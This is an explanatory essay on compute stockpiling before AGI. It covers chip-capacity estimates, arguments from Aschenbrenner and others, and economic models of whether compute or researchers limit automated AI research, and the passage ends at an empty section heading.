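# Compute stockpiling before AGI: does hardware decide who leads once AI systems do the research?

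## What is a compute stockpile, and what is the case for building one?

Compute is the computing power available for AI work, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. A compute stockpile is compute that a developer secures ahead of need, by owning chips or signing long contracts for them, whether or not it uses them in the meantime.

Interest in such stockpiles comes from a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people can. Around the time AGI arrives, there may be a period when AI systems do most, though perhaps not all, of the thinking in AI research. A laboratory's research staff would then be mostly copies of its own model. Each copy needs chips to run on, so the number of chips a laboratory has might determine how much research it gets done. Some people conclude that developers, and perhaps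 governments, should acquire as much compute as they can beforehand.

### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that performs many calculations at once. Such chips are far better than ordinary processors at training and running AI models because most of the computation can happen in parallel, according to the *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI development scenario AI 2027. Nvidia sells most AI chips, as graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has the Trainium.

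Laboratories use these chips to conduct research, train models and run the trained models for customers, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Training compute goes into the run that produces a finished model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas before that run, for instance by trying a new design on a small model to see whether to use it in the large one. Inference compute runs a finished model. Today it is mostly used to answer users, but it would also be used for an automated researcher, a running copy of an AI system that does research work a person would otherwise do.

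Final training runs use a surprisingly small share of AI laboratories' chips, although they get most of the publicity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference. Epoch's earlier work on 2024 found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and that other laboratories show the same pattern. Automated researchers would need inference compute to think and experiment compute to test their ideas, and these two uses would compete for the same chips.

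Laboratories can move much of their capacity between these uses. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, and the laboratory may be unable to move the chips that run those services to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that including or excluding these chips changes the totals for the two companies by around 10 to 25%. Only the chips a laboratory can redirect matter when planning a workforce of automated researchers.

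### Adding up unlike chips

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of computing capacity. Analysts therefore convert each type into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100, while Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. A company with a million TPUv7s therefore has about three and a half times the capacity of one with a million Trainium2s.

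H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic and leave out memory, the speed of the links between chips, and the hours a chip spends waiting. The totals are also uncertain, because laboratories seldom publish chip counts. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. It based this on the electrical power the company disclosed and assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles Nvidia's sales over the same years. A gap of 10 or 20 per cent between two laboratories is well within that margin of error.

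### Owned, rented, lent out

A company stockpiles compute by securing capacity, which means a claim on a certain number of chips from a certain date, with the building and electricity to run them. Hardly anyone proposes storing idle chips, since computing time can't be saved for later as oil can, and any hour a chip sits unused is lost. Axios reports in *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) that Meta, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon order Nvidia chips years ahead with future supply in mind.

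Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that the five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. All except Meta run established cloud businesses that rent part of their capacity to others.

The frontier labs, whose models are at or near the highest capability available, mostly do not own the compute they use. Cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that specialises in AI. Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs receive an allocation from their parent companies, which also want chips for advertising and other products. The exception was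 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned most of its compute until SpaceX bought it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning hardware, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

A rented fleet can still be a stockpile if the contract is long enough. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so the same chips stay in its fleet for several years while new ones arrive. Such a contract secures a place in the queue for chips much as a purchase would, but renting is riskier because some providers run rival laboratories. Google and SpaceX, for example, both rent chips to Anthropic and develop frontier models themselves. If automated researchers became as valuable as the argument for stockpiling supposes, a provider that could run its own on those chips would have a good reason not to renew the contract.

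An owner with more capacity than it needs can also rent it out, as SpaceX has done with part of its data centres, so a developer can build early without leaving the chips idle. How much of the cost this recovers depends on the price of chips at the time.

### The argument, step by step

Here is the full case for having more chips than anyone else. Each line can be challenged, and a different question tests each one.

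1. AI systems will do most AI research. The doubt here concerns what human researchers and expert data still add.
2. Chips limit how many copies of those systems a laboratory can run. This needs an account of why chips would come to matter more than researchers. It also raises the question of whether a laboratory with fewer chips can catch up by using more AI researchers.
3. Nobody can multiply chips quickly. If somebody could, there would be little point in holding them in advance, so this line bears on whether to secure chips early or to buy them when the need comes.
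4. Rival laboratories will have similar models. Better algorithms could upset this, and it is unclear whether they would shrink a hardware lead or widen it.
5. So the laboratory with more chips leads. The present record offers a partial check, since one can ask whether the laboratory with the most compute is ahead today. How long such a lead could last, and what governments might do about it, is a further matter.

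The assumption that laboratories have similar models matters more than its place in the list suggests. If one laboratory's model did twice as much useful research per chip as another's, that laboratory could match the other with half the hardware. The number of chips therefore decides who leads only when laboratories get roughly the same amount of useful research from each chip.

A person could also accept every claim in the list and still have no reason to buy chips early. The list ends with a conclusion about who leads. It leaves out what chips cost now, what they will cost in three years, and how else the money could be used in the meantime, which also affect when stockpiling is a sound strategy.

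### Where the argument comes from

The best-known version of the case is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Lawfare pointed out at the time that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. That financial interest is a reason to want his numbers checked by people who don't share it, though it doesn't refute his argument.

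Aschenbrenner's chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* supplies the first two steps. He expected the chip fleets of 2027 to run many millions of automated researchers. A laboratory could teach one of them the job and then copy it, whereas each human recruit needs training. He thought some chips would have to be kept for experiments and for training new models, and he called the shortage of compute for experiments probably the most important brake on the process. Even so, he guessed that a workforce a million times larger might speed up algorithmic progress about tenfold.

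In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI, and observes that DeepMind did not seem to be massively outpacing OpenAI in algorithms. This counts against the idea that the lab with the most chips wins, though a rumour from 2024 is weak evidence. Aschenbrenner himself used it to argue that compute was less of a bottleneck than some believed, so anyone who cites his essay in support of stockpiling has to address it.

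His chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* comes closer to the conclusion when it discusses the supply of hardware. He wrote there, in brackets and without developing the point, that after AGI "having the most compute will probably still really matter". He does explain why a company would start early, which is that it cannot simply rent one of the largest clusters in the world for three months. GPUs might take a year to arrive, and power, land, permits and construction take much longer.

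Aschenbrenner thought chips were a smaller constraint than electricity. AI chips then took up probably less than a tenth of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, so there was room to expand. However, the packaging that joins chips to memory was already in short supply. If he is right, the third step is a claim about working data centres, and chips would be of little use to a developer without power and a site. He urged the United States to build the data centres at home, with natural gas and lighter permitting, but he did not advise any individual laboratory to stockpile compute.

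*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that compute resembles oil in being valuable, scarce, concentrated and controllable. Its best evidence is about supply. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95% of the market for AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Nobody can double the capacity of that supply chain quickly, which supports the third step.

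The essay is weaker as evidence about a near-AGI world. IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, and it points to the long correlation between training compute and test scores. Both facts come from a time when people did the research, and spending more on chips than on staff does not show that the next dollar is better spent on chips. IAPS turns to the future only at the end, where it says compute "may" become convertible into many forms of cognitive labour over the coming decade or decades and quotes an unnamed researcher's view that "owning more will always be good". The essay comes no closer than this to recommending a stockpile, and IAPS grants earlier that the rival view, in which talent and data matter about as much as compute, has some merit.

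Other writers support the first step but go no further. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2026, predicted that each frontier laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two as research became automated. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cognitive labour available from AI models grows more than twentyfold a year, and quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center". This estimate combines growth from more inference compute and larger training runs with growth from better training methods and later enhancements to the models. Part of the growth therefore comes from software, which buying chips would not secure.

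Mark Zuckerberg is the most explicit advocate of stockpiling among the heads of laboratories. On an earnings call in October 2025, he said that people expect superintelligence in anything from a few years to well over seven, and that the right strategy was to "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the earliest dates (Meta, 2025). He added that if it took longer, Meta would use the extra compute in its core business, CTech reported. This is a stockpile as defined above, because the capacity is built for one purpose and used for another until it is needed.

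Zuckerberg has invested in researchers as well as chips. In July 2025 he promised investors both an "elite, talent-dense team" and "unparalleled compute" (Fortune, 2025). A year later Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that hiring technical staff, particularly AI talent, was still driving up the company's pay bill. This hiring does not contradict the case for stockpiling, because a firm that expected AI copies to take over the research would still need people until they did. But Meta's spending is not evidence that human talent has stopped mattering.

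In July 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that there were buyers for capacity waiting to be used. Meta was getting many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it", he said (Meta, 2026), and PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* quotes him as saying there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". He preferred to keep the chips and build products on them because the margins were better. He was, however, justifying very large spending to the investors who fund it. Meta's capital spending that quarter was $31.1 billion, which left free cash flow of $784 million even though its advertising business took in $59.4 billion.

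## Why would chips matter more than researchers once AI does the research?

Today, a laboratory that wants more research done has to hire more researchers, who take years to train and can't be copied. Hiring them from a rival doesn't increase the total number. A trained model is a file that a laboratory can copy as often as it likes. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), takes up about 500 gigabytes, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). But running each copy takes compute. If the copies could do research as well as staff do, the size of the workforce would equal the laboratory's inference compute divided by the compute that one copy needs.

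The supply of chips also grows faster than the supply of experts. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, and no hiring programme could match that for long. When a laboratory finishes training a model, it also already has many of the chips it needs to run it. The essay *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei as expecting that the resources used for training could then run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

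### Turning chips into researchers

To estimate how many workers a fleet of chips could replace, analysts usually compare the number of tokens the chips can produce with the number needed to do one person's work. Tokens are the fragments of text, each a little shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* applies this method to OpenAI in late 2025, when the company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. At the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, these could perform around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation based on the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch's final median estimate was 19 trillion.

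It is harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day's work. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, that is about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could have deployed the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. When METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, tested GPT-5 on software tasks, the model typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. That lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

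An older method divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain and gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch says the two methods differ by a factor of around 500, though its own figures give about 70. Either way, these workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could already do, which did not include most research.

A similar calculation for automated researchers needs a few more assumptions. Suppose a laboratory has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. It gives 10% of them to automated researchers and keeps the rest for customers, training and experiments. Suppose also that each H100-equivalent produces 500 tokens a second, close to the 460 that Epoch's figures for OpenAI imply, and that an hour of expert research takes 1 million tokens. That is the top of GPT-5's range on software tasks, chosen because research is probably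 harder. The last assumptions are that the chips run day and night and that the model is good enough to do the research.

The 170,000 H100-equivalents then produce 85 million tokens a second, or about 306 billion an hour. That is enough to run roughly 300,000 AI researchers at once. Running around the clock, they match the hours of 1.3 million people on a 40-hour week.

| Assumption | Value used | Researchers if the value is ten times lower | Researchers if it is ten times higher |
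|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | 1.7 million | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Share given to automated researchers | 10% | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Tokens per second from each H100-equivalent | 500 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Tokens per hour of expert work | 1 million | 3 million | 30,000 |

Two tenfold errors in the same direction would change the answer to 3,000 or 30 million. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier laboratories together employ around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. The automated workforce would still outnumber them after any single error in the table, but might not after two.

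Some of these errors are more likely than others. A fleet ten times larger is plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, and at those rates spending rises tenfold in about two years. A tenfold larger share is impossible in practice, because it would leave nothing for customers, training or experiments, but a much smaller share is easy to imagine. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that most data-centre compute will serve customers, and that it is odd to assume a laboratory would fill its training cluster with copies of the model it has just trained.

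Output per chip depends heavily on how much text each copy of the model has to keep in memory. To produce a token, a rack of chips reads the whole model out of memory, and one read can serve hundreds of sessions at once. The rack must also read each session's stored text separately. Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request came with 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if each came with 128,000. Per H100-equivalent, that is a drop from about 2,300 tokens a second to 60.

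Research agents probably belong near the low end, since they have to keep code, papers and earlier results in context. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from stored prompts the agents are rereading. So 500 tokens a second may be too high, and 30,000 researchers could be a better estimate than 300,000 for a model that needs as much compute as GPT-5.

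The number of agents a company runs at once is also a poor measure of how many researchers they replace. At 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed Epoch thinks users expect, one session takes about eight hours to write a million tokens. The laboratory in the example would have 2.4 million sessions open to do the work of 300,000 people, or eight sessions for each person.

Agents also depend heavily on memory, which H100-equivalents leave out. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. A Russian press report on the same data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that one GB300 has about eight times the modelled agent capacity of an H200, an older Nvidia chip. In H100-equivalents, it counts for only about two and a half times as much. The eightfold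 figure is uncertain because the GB300 reached about half its modelled throughput in a test. Even so, two laboratories with the same number of H100-equivalents could run quite different numbers of agents.

Forecasts for the next few years give much larger numbers. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers should ship from 2025 through 2027, since memory limits how many chips they can make. They estimate that the resulting hardware could run enough of today's most capable agents to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that needs less compute, the same hardware would match 8 billion. These estimates measure hours of work, not its quality, so switching to the smaller-compute model wouldn't necessarily produce more research.

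These totals cover the whole world's supply, and any one laboratory gets only part of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 a single company will run about a million AI copies, thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6% of its compute. That is equivalent to 50 million people thinking at normal speed, over 150 times the number in the worked example. The forecast expects large gains in algorithmic efficiency by then and assumes mostly specialised inference chips.

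### Why people and compute stop multiplying each other

If one person had to approve every experiment, 300,000 automated researchers would be of little use because they would spend most of their time waiting. In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to an economy when AI can do everything people do. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

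Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of tasks. People can do a task, or computers can do it at a cost of α units of compute, so the amount of work done on it is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour and Q is the compute assigned to the task. If AI cannot do the task at all, α is infinite.

He calls a task bottleneck work if output cannot grow indefinitely without more of it, or if its value would otherwise rise without limit. His examples include producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its price stays bounded. He suggests hospitality and the arts as examples, and says that even the work of academic economists may be supplementary.

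An invented example shows why the last task that still needs humans matters so much. Suppose research consists of two tasks, choosing experiments and running them, and output is the square root of the product of the work done on each. A laboratory has 100 researchers and 10,000 units of compute, and one unit of compute does as much work as one person on any task that AI can do.

At first AI can only run experiments, so people have to choose which ones to run. With 100 researchers and 10,000 units of compute, the laboratory's output is √(100 × 10,000), or 1,000. Another researcher would raise it by about 5, and another unit of compute by about 0.05. Without researchers there would be no output, however many chips the laboratory had.

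Then a new model can choose experiments too. The laboratory now divides its 10,100 units of effort, human and machine, equally between the two tasks, and output rises to √(5,050 × 5,050), or 5,050, which is half the total effort. Another researcher adds 0.5 to output, the same as another unit of compute, whereas under the old model a researcher was worth 100 units of compute. If all 100 researchers resigned, output would fall by 1%.

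Adding chips also raises output much more once both tasks are automated. A hundredfold increase in compute then raises output about 99-fold, whereas it would have raised output only tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, while people chose the experiments.

Restrepo proves the general version. If all work is bottleneck work, output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + the compute that all human work is worth)

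where A is the output from one more unit of compute. To value people in this way, he takes the most computationally demanding task that someone with a given skill can do and asks how much compute would replace them in it. Supplementary work that people keep adds a further term but doesn't hold back growth. As Q becomes very large, the human terms become a rounding error, and output grows at the same rate as compute.

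People could go on doing essential, or bottleneck, work, but Restrepo argues that AI systems would do it alongside them. Trade theory might suggest that some of this work would be left to people even if AI could do all of it, because countries gain by specialising in what they do relatively well. But the number of people is fixed, while the need for bottleneck work grows. As everything else expanded, the work reserved for people would become so scarce and valuable that it would be worth putting compute into it too.

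He then applies the same reasoning to science. Scientific work improves the technology that the whole economy uses, and β measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances. Once AI can do all scientific work, technology grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, and output grows at that rate plus the growth rate of compute. If β were 2 and compute grew 30% a year, technology would grow 15% a year and output 45%. Growth speeds up but does not explode, because that would require the amount of compute to explode too.

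Wages stay above zero in this economy because a person who does a task saves the compute that would otherwise do it, and employers will pay up to the value of that compute. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, when an engineer might charge $50 to $100. For work that AI could fully replace, competition would pull the engineer's pay towards the lower range, unless demand for automated work made compute more expensive. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if compute and human skill were the only scarce resources.

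In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute settles at A, and compute takes nearly all income because there is so much of it, not because each chip keeps gaining value. If compute is the scarce factor during the transition, the value of each unit falls steadily toward A, so chips are worth most to whoever has them early. If missing algorithms hold automation back, the value of compute can jump when a new model takes over a task, as in the example above. His equations also imply that, with automated science, a unit of compute becomes more productive as technology improves.

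All this rests on strong assumptions. The model assumes that every kind of work takes a finite amount of compute, that this amount eventually stops changing, that compute grows without limit for reasons outside the model, that markets are competitive, and that doubling every input doubles the work done. A laboratory's research might fail that last condition, for example if its automated researchers got in one another's way or ran short of compute for experiments. Restrepo's model also has no rival laboratories, so the idea that a laboratory with twice a competitor's chips would do twice as much research is an extension of his result.

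Timing is a bigger problem for using the model to justify a stockpile. Restrepo's conclusion applies after AI has taken over every bottleneck, which may not yet have happened in a near-AGI world. As long as one essential task still needs people, the laboratory remains in the first half of the example, where a researcher is worth a hundred units of compute. If algorithms are what holds automation back, Restrepo expects large temporary pay premiums for workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do, so human talent could become more valuable shortly before its value falls sharply.

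### What laboratories spend on chips and people now

Compute is already the largest cost at the laboratories whose accounts are visible. The shares below are calculated from Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company and period | Total expenses | Compute for research and development | Compute for inference | Compute as a share of expenses |
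|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 70% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | $142 million | $38 million | 57% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | $183 million | $9 million | 62% |

The Chinese figures come from documents the companies published when they listed their shares, while Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections and are less certain. MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times. Anthropic's remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has since grown to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about as much as its total expenses for 2025.

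A company can spend heavily on compute and still need people to do research. Economists often assume that research inputs multiply each other, as in the first half of the example, so research would stop if the staff left. On that assumption, a company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to how strongly output responds to it. If compute takes about 70% of the research budget and staff 30%, then 10% more compute raises output by about 7%, and 10% more staff raises it by about 3%.

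Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used a formula of this kind to study deep-learning research before large language models dominated it. They gathered the compute costs and performance of 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021, and estimated the skill of the research teams from their publications. Their results implied that a firm doing research with deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering generally. So compute was unusually important to AI research well before anyone could automate it. But people did all the research in their data, so the estimate doesn't cover research in which AI can replace them.

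Laboratories now pay for AI labour as well as for people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". This spending directs inference compute to the company's own work instead of its customers. A workforce of automated researchers would begin this way, although spending on coding agents is little evidence of whether they can do research without people. Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research. The following month it tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

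## Can a laboratory with fewer chips catch up by using more AI researchers?

Automated researchers run on chips, so a laboratory with more chips can also have more researchers. A laboratory with fewer chips might try to make up the difference by having its researchers design experiments more carefully, or work out which ones aren't worth running, so that each discovery needs less compute. How much this helps depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, and people who study AI progress disagree widely about that.

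### Compute and labour in one formula

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. For AI research, the output Y is the pace at which AI software improves. The inputs are experiment compute, K, and cognitive labour, L, which means thinking by people or AI systems. A common choice is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

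Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on compute, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so the scarcer one limits output. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the one behind the earlier example of choosing and running experiments, where extra work on one task always helped, but by less each time.

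Tom Davidson applies the formula to AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software, with the stock of chips held fixed. Sceptics object that good ideas get harder to find and testing them takes compute, so AI researchers would end up waiting for chips, however many researchers there were.

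Suppose compute (K) and labour (L) both equal 1 today, α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. If labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero because ρ is negative, and the rate of software progress (Y) approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. On these assumptions, even an endless supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

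Small changes in ρ change the ceiling a lot. Researchers at Epoch AI, who had raised the objection, cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson says he has heard of economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, and he gives the corresponding ceilings as 2 to 100. The table applies the formula to different amounts of labour.

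| Cognitive labour, with compute fixed | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the choice of ρ hardly matters. Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the difference within that range is small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, since the pace already differs threefold across that range when labour has grown a thousandfold.

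Under the same formula, if ρ is −0.2 and a laboratory's human staff stays fixed, unlimited chips would speed up its research only 32-fold.

### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI laboratories themselves. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for years between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each company picks the mix of researchers and compute that gets its research done at the lowest cost. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the company should use more compute per employee, and the size of that shift reveals σ:

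ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

The first version of the calculation gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, because compute had become much cheaper relative to wages and compute per employee had risen more than in proportion. An elasticity that high would make the two strong substitutes, so there would be no ceiling on how much a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could increase its research output by adding AI researchers.

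Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growth in model size. Tests on a tiny model may be a poor guide to how an idea will work in the largest one, so researchers may need experiments close to the frontier in size. They estimated the number of such experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of frontier-scale experiments rises too.

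The result reverses because compute became cheaper while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of a unit of compute halves while the largest training run becomes four times as large, an experiment at 1% of that size costs twice as much. The companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute throughout the period. If they wanted raw compute, that share grew as compute got cheaper, as one would expect if compute could replace staff. But if they wanted frontier-scale experiments, they were spending more on something whose price had risen, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

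There is some reason to prefer the frontier version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The frontier version also depends on the weakest data, though. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

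An error in the ratio could badly distort the answer if it changed over time, though being wrong by the same factor every year would do no harm. Davidson believes the number of frontier-scale experiments the world can run has fallen a good deal in ten years. The other data are also rough, with only 27 observations, staff counts that include people who don't do research, and many wages taken from job adverts and salary websites. The two estimates are useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on what counts as an experiment.

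### Could better researchers get round the limit?

The economic estimates from factories describe what happens when a firm hires more workers of the same kind. Automated researchers could also think faster than people, and later versions could be more capable. Davidson reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern the effect of better researchers, which the factory estimates leave out.

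Davidson also doubts that the estimates apply to a software intelligence explosion, which would raise the ratio of labour to capital by many orders of magnitude. The estimates often come from settings where that ratio varies only about twofold. Studies over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. That reorganisation takes people years or decades, but he suggests that fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

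His more important argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laboratory doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, it can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of researchers, so the scarce input would no longer be fixed.

The critics count only experiments near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms stretch research compute and training compute equally, so the number of such experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from smaller and smaller tests. He adds that if frontier-scale experiments were essential, the fall in their number should already have slowed algorithmic progress. But his total covers the whole world, and a laboratory whose budget grew as fast as its training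 runs could have kept running as many of these experiments as before. Small tests may also miss the most important improvements. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate.

The answer may differ between kinds of research. Some improvements come from better data or better tools around a finished model, and these may need few large experiments. Davidson argues that AI researchers would concentrate on whichever route needed the least compute, so sceptics have to show that every route needs too much. He still takes the compute bottleneck seriously, and gives a software intelligence explosion a 10 to 40% chance. He defines this as an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

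In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question by imagining a laboratory with far worse staff. They compare three companies with the same total compute to use up.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
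| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Like a frontier laboratory | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp represents a laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they can do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that SlowCorp would make at most about a tenth of NormalCorp's progress. He argues that if losing so much labour would be that damaging, an equal gain should help about as much. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

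The obvious objection is that cutting an input can reduce output far more than increasing it by the same factor raises it. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a farm, which would lose most of its wheat with a hundredth of its usual water but would hardly improve its harvest with a hundred times the usual amount. They think the example has little force for AI research. The compute used in the field has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and there was no narrow range in which compute and labour were in balance. They also imagine aliens who work 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that working at human speed would not help them.

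Critics can still reasonably reply that if frontier-scale experiments are what count, the history of compute doesn't test the claim, because the number of those experiments has not grown ten-million-fold. SlowCorp is also a strange comparison because its 800 people would have to use a year's worth of a giant fleet's compute in one week, with methods designed for a normal laboratory. A company that had always had slow staff and plentiful chips would have automated far more of its work, and nobody knows how well it would do. The thought experiment makes a very low ceiling harder to believe, but the figure of 20 is still a guess.

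### What experiments could settle

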